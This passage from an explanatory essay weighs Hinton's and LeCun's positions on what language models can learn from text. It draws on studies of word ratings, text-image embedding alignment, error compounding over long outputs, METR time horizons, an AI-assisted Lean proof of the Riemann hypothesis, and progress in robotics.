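Hinton could reply that orbits are too narrow a subject. A model of human writing also has to predict text about tides, rockets and falling apples, and Newton's law would help with all of them. Many books also state the law outright. This reply is reasonable, and neither experiment rules it out, because both used coordinates rather than text.

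### What words reveal about the senses

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with ratings by thousands of people. Seven scales covered general features, such as how exciting or how concrete a word is. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five covered actions with different parts of the body.

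The table gives the number of scales on which the researchers found no clear evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Training data | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

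This is some of the best evidence for LeCun's claim that text leaves out a lot about the physical world. The two text-only models did not reach the human standard on any scale for the senses or actions. GPT-4 did much better, and its largest gains over GPT-3.5 were on the scales closely related to vision. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, but it isn't obvious why a larger model would improve mainly on visual scales. Gemini's results show that training on images doesn't guarantee success. All four models date from 2023 or earlier.

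A model that rates words poorly may still have the information but use the scale incorrectly. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings and measured how closely its pattern of similarities between words matched people's, with 1 as a perfect match. The score on English words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the score for actions still rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

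These results suggest that the model already had much of the relevant structure, but its output didn't reflect it without help. They don't show that text alone was enough to produce that structure, since GPT-4o-mini was also trained on images and the ratings are reports of human experience.

### Do text and images lead to the same embeddings?

If Hinton is right that networks find the structure behind their data, a network trained on text and another trained on images should discover some of the same structure. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens more as models grow, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis.

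Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, argue that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to get there. They used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to DINOv2, a vision network trained without text, and the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption according to a language model. The score is the fraction of those ten captions that belong to the ten similar images, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

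Their own text model, a JEPA, learned from the texts that accompany 940 million web images. It was trained to give similar embeddings to different texts about the same image, with a penalty to prevent collapse. It compared the embeddings directly, without the predictor that V-JEPA 2 uses.

| Text model | Weights | Match with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts about one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
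| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA, altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |

The first three models were trained on the same texts and had encoders of the same size, so the differences between them come from the training method. On texts from the same collection, the best method needed 21.6 million training samples to reach about the same score that next-token prediction reached with 900 million.

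Balestriero and LeCun attribute this to what the two halves of each training example have in common. Two people's descriptions of the same beach share a subject but are worded differently. The beginning and end of a document also share the author's style, so a next-token model uses part of its embeddings for style. This helps it predict text but not match pictures. In an idealised setting, the two prove that separate JEPAs for text and images learn the same embeddings, apart from a rotation, if their training pairs connect the same scenes. The proof assumes that each text or image fully determines its scene, which real captions don't.

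However, the results don't show that JEPA is better in general, because the JEPA trained on altered copies of one text did worst. The advantage came from information about which texts described the same image, which ordinary writing doesn't include. An image-captioning model had also written two of the three texts for each image, so the "text" model learned indirectly from vision. In a smaller experiment, replacing those captions with paraphrases of the original text reduced the score from 0.107 to 0.060.

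The comparison with the 72-billion-weight model is therefore not a fair test of two ways of learning from text alone. That model's score also gives Hinton some support, at about 15 times the score expected by chance. But even the best model matched fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average, and a model can group captions of falling cups correctly without being able to predict where a cup will land.

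## What did each position imply about AI's future abilities, and what has happened?

If LeCun is right, LLMs will stop improving well before they reach human ability, however large they become, and machines will remain clumsy in the physical world until researchers find a different way to train them. If Hinton is right, networks of the same general kind will keep getting better at reasoning, and will learn faster once they can see and touch things.

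These forecasts differ most on reasoning. Both men expect a system that has only read text to struggle with physical objects, so clumsy robots fit either view.

### LeCun's predictions

In January 2022, LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example that became well known. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so no language model would learn it, however powerful it became.

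This prediction was wrong, since chatbots were answering the question correctly by 2023. LeCun could reply that his own interview had put the answer into writing, but a model could also have inferred it from what people write about friction, trains and spilled drinks. A better defence is that "it moves with the table" is only a rough answer, and you can't use it to work out how hard you can push the table before a tall vase falls over.

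In March 2024 LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that feeding images to language models might improve them, but would not give them even a cat's or a dog's understanding of the world. Two months later he told the *Financial Times* that LLMs would never be able to reason and plan like humans. According to Slashdot's summary, he also said they could answer accurately only if they had the right training data, and that his alternative might take ten years. In May 2026, on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, he bet that JEPA would succeed within five years. Neither period has ended, so it is too early to judge his alternative by these dates.

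### Hinton's predictions

Hinton's best-known forecasts are about superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people. In May 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he expected, without much confidence, that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years (between 2028 and 2043).

In November 2026 he told the American television programme *Firing Line* that he used to think superintelligence was 10 or 20 years away, but that people inside the big technology companies now worry it could arrive within a few years, according to a Chinese translation of the interview, 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). He was partly reporting other people's fears, but a few years from 2026 is near the early end of his 2023 range.

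These dates are only a loose test of his views on language, because LLMs could understand text well and still take decades to surpass people at everything. His prediction that LLMs would learn to use reasoning to correct their first guesses is easier to check, and developers have since built models that do this.

### Do errors build up?

LeCun had a mathematical reason to expect LLMs to fail at long tasks. An LLM writes one token at a time, and any token might take the answer off course. Suppose this happens with probability e at each token, the errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

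P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that independence was a very strong assumption. Some tokens are much riskier than others, and a model that has understood a problem is likely to get many of the following tokens right.

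The assumption that a model can't recover from errors matters even more. If a model that gets 1 token in 1,000 wrong writes a 10,000-token program in ten equal parts, each part has a 37% chance of being right the first time. If a perfect checker tests each part and the model can try each one up to ten times, the chance of finishing the whole program correctly rises from 0.005% to about 90%. Real checkers are less reliable, but the example shows how much correction can help.

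The formula also doesn't say that e must stay the same. The answer length at which a model succeeds half the time is

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e,

so halving the error rate doubles this length. Even if LeCun's assumptions were true, LLMs could keep getting better at long tasks as long as e kept falling.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, similarly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the estimated time a skilled person would need. The longest time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling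 about every 3.6 months.

If a task that takes a person 27 times as long also requires 27 times as many tokens, then on LeCun's assumptions the error rate per token would have had to fall by a factor of 27 in 20 months. Models probably became more accurate, but they also became better at testing their work and fixing their mistakes.

The exact figures are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated rather than measured how long they would take people. A time horizon of 27 hours also means that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. Still, the trend is the opposite of what you would expect if errors made long tasks hopeless.

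### Mathematics

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. He said he had found it "working with Claude", the company's AI model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

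Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers had confirmed that the code proved the right statement and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

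LeCun's formula doesn't apply here because Lean rejects invalid steps, so an author can correct them. If it did apply, and each line were a single token with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of writing 17 million correct lines would be about 1 in 10⁷³⁸⁷. LeCun could fairly point out that Lean is not an LLM.

The proof is nevertheless strong evidence against his 2024 claim that LLMs can answer accurately only with the right training data. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude can't have copied the proof.

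*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge, an expert, repeatedly guided Claude over several months. By contrast, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do without help, while the claimed Riemann proof better shows how deep AI-assisted reasoning can go.

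Hinton's forecast has done best in mathematics. He told *Firing Line* that AI is already better at mathematics than almost all mathematicians. He also said that most professional mathematicians expect that, within ten years at most, it will develop branches of mathematics that people can't understand. The Riemann proof shows how that could happen. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *Quanta* expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it.

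### Did LeCun narrow his claim?

LeCun replied in 2026 that LLMs are much better suited to some tasks than others. In Paris he argued that they handle sequences of symbols well but do not understand the physical world, according to The Next Web. At a press event in Seoul in October, he said that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. The Seoul remarks come from IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald article.

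LeCun made a similar exception when he argued that AI won't take over the world. He reportedly said that current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

This is narrower than his 2024 claim to the *Financial Times* that LLMs had a very limited understanding of logic and could not reason "in any reasonable definition of the term". Proving a difficult theorem is reasoning by any ordinary definition. An exception for mathematics and software is also large, since it includes much of the work that people used to cite as proof of human intelligence.

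LeCun can defend his older claim by saying it was about pure LLMs, and that today's systems add search, checking and further training. The distinction is fair, but it makes his forecast much less useful, because companies built these systems by extending LLMs, the approach he said would fail.

LeCun's views on the physical world have changed much less. In 2024 he was already pointing out that tasks people consider difficult, such as passing exams, are often easier for computers than tasks people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup. His explanation for why text is easier to predict than video also predates the recent mathematical results, though he hadn't used it to predict them.

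However, this does not explain why LLMs are better at some tasks that consist of reading and writing than at others. If discrete symbols were what mattered, LLMs should be about equally good at all such tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although philosophy consists of discrete symbols just as much as algebra does.

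A computer can check many of the answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful solutions more likely. Newsroom America says this method has driven the gains in both subjects, but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The ability to check answers therefore explains the record better than LeCun's distinction between symbols and the physical world, though both may matter.

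### Robots and driverless cars

LeCun's forecast looks most accurate in robotics. In Seoul, he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). Robotics companies have filmed their machines loading dishwashers, but a video of one success doesn't show how often a robot would succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen.

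The compounding-error argument is more convincing for robots than for chatbots, because a programmer can delete a bad line of code and try again, but a robot can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a glass. If a chore has 20 steps and a robot completes each one correctly 97% of the time, it will complete all 20 without an error only 54% of the time.

LeCun also points out that there are no Level 5 driverless cars, which could drive anywhere a person can, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Both points are true, but Level 5 is a very demanding standard. Waymo already carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, using Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within a limited area or under certain conditions.

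Waymo's success shows that a car can drive well without learning the way a teenager does. It doesn't resolve LeCun's complaint about how much machines need in order to learn a new skill, because Waymo's cars have years of driving data, as well as detailed maps and sensors that people lack. A teenager also has about 16 years' experience of moving around before the first driving lesson.

Other researchers share LeCun's diagnosis. Leslie Kaelbling, who studies robotics at MIT, said in July 2026 that large amounts of data were unlikely to be enough to produce general-purpose robots. She thinks robots must also be able to predict the results of their actions, work out what people want and make plans, as reported by Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in *[현장] 캘블링 MIT 교수 "범용 로봇, 데이터보다 현실 이해·인과 추론 필요"*.

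The solution may still include language models. In October, Quentin Garrido of AMI Labs, who led the V-JEPA study of intuitive physics, proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models. These models, usually built from multimodal language models, take in images and an instruction and quickly choose a movement. A world model would add predictions of what each movement will do. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that Garrido described research in which a robot succeeded at 70% of its tasks. That is promising, but a 30% failure rate is too high for housework.

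### Why this isn't a clean test of "language alone"

The leading models of late 2026 learn from images as well as text, unlike the text-only LLMs that LeCun described in 2022. When one correctly predicts how a stack of plates will fall, the answer alone doesn't show whether it learned this from text or from images. Multimodal models have taken over, as Hinton expected.

Images are a less plausible explanation for success in mathematics, since it's hard to see how photographs would help a model prove a theorem. Reinforcement learning matters much more here, because a model that practises on checkable problems learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from what people have written.

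This complicates both men's arguments. The best mathematical systems needed more than the next-word prediction that Hinton emphasises. LeCun says that machines should learn what their actions will cause, and a model does a simple version of this when it writes a line of Lean and gets feedback on whether the checker accepts it. The checker returns a symbolic result almost immediately and uses very few resources, while a robot has to wait for a physical result, such as a cup landing.

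Robots' failures are also hard to interpret. A robot may drop a plate because it doesn't understand plates, because its fingers can't feel the plate slipping, or because its motors are too slow. Training data for robots is harder to collect than text, since companies can take text from the internet but must usually record robot movements one at a time. LeCun predicted slow progress in robotics, but progress would probably have been slow even if text contained everything a machine needs to know about the physical world.
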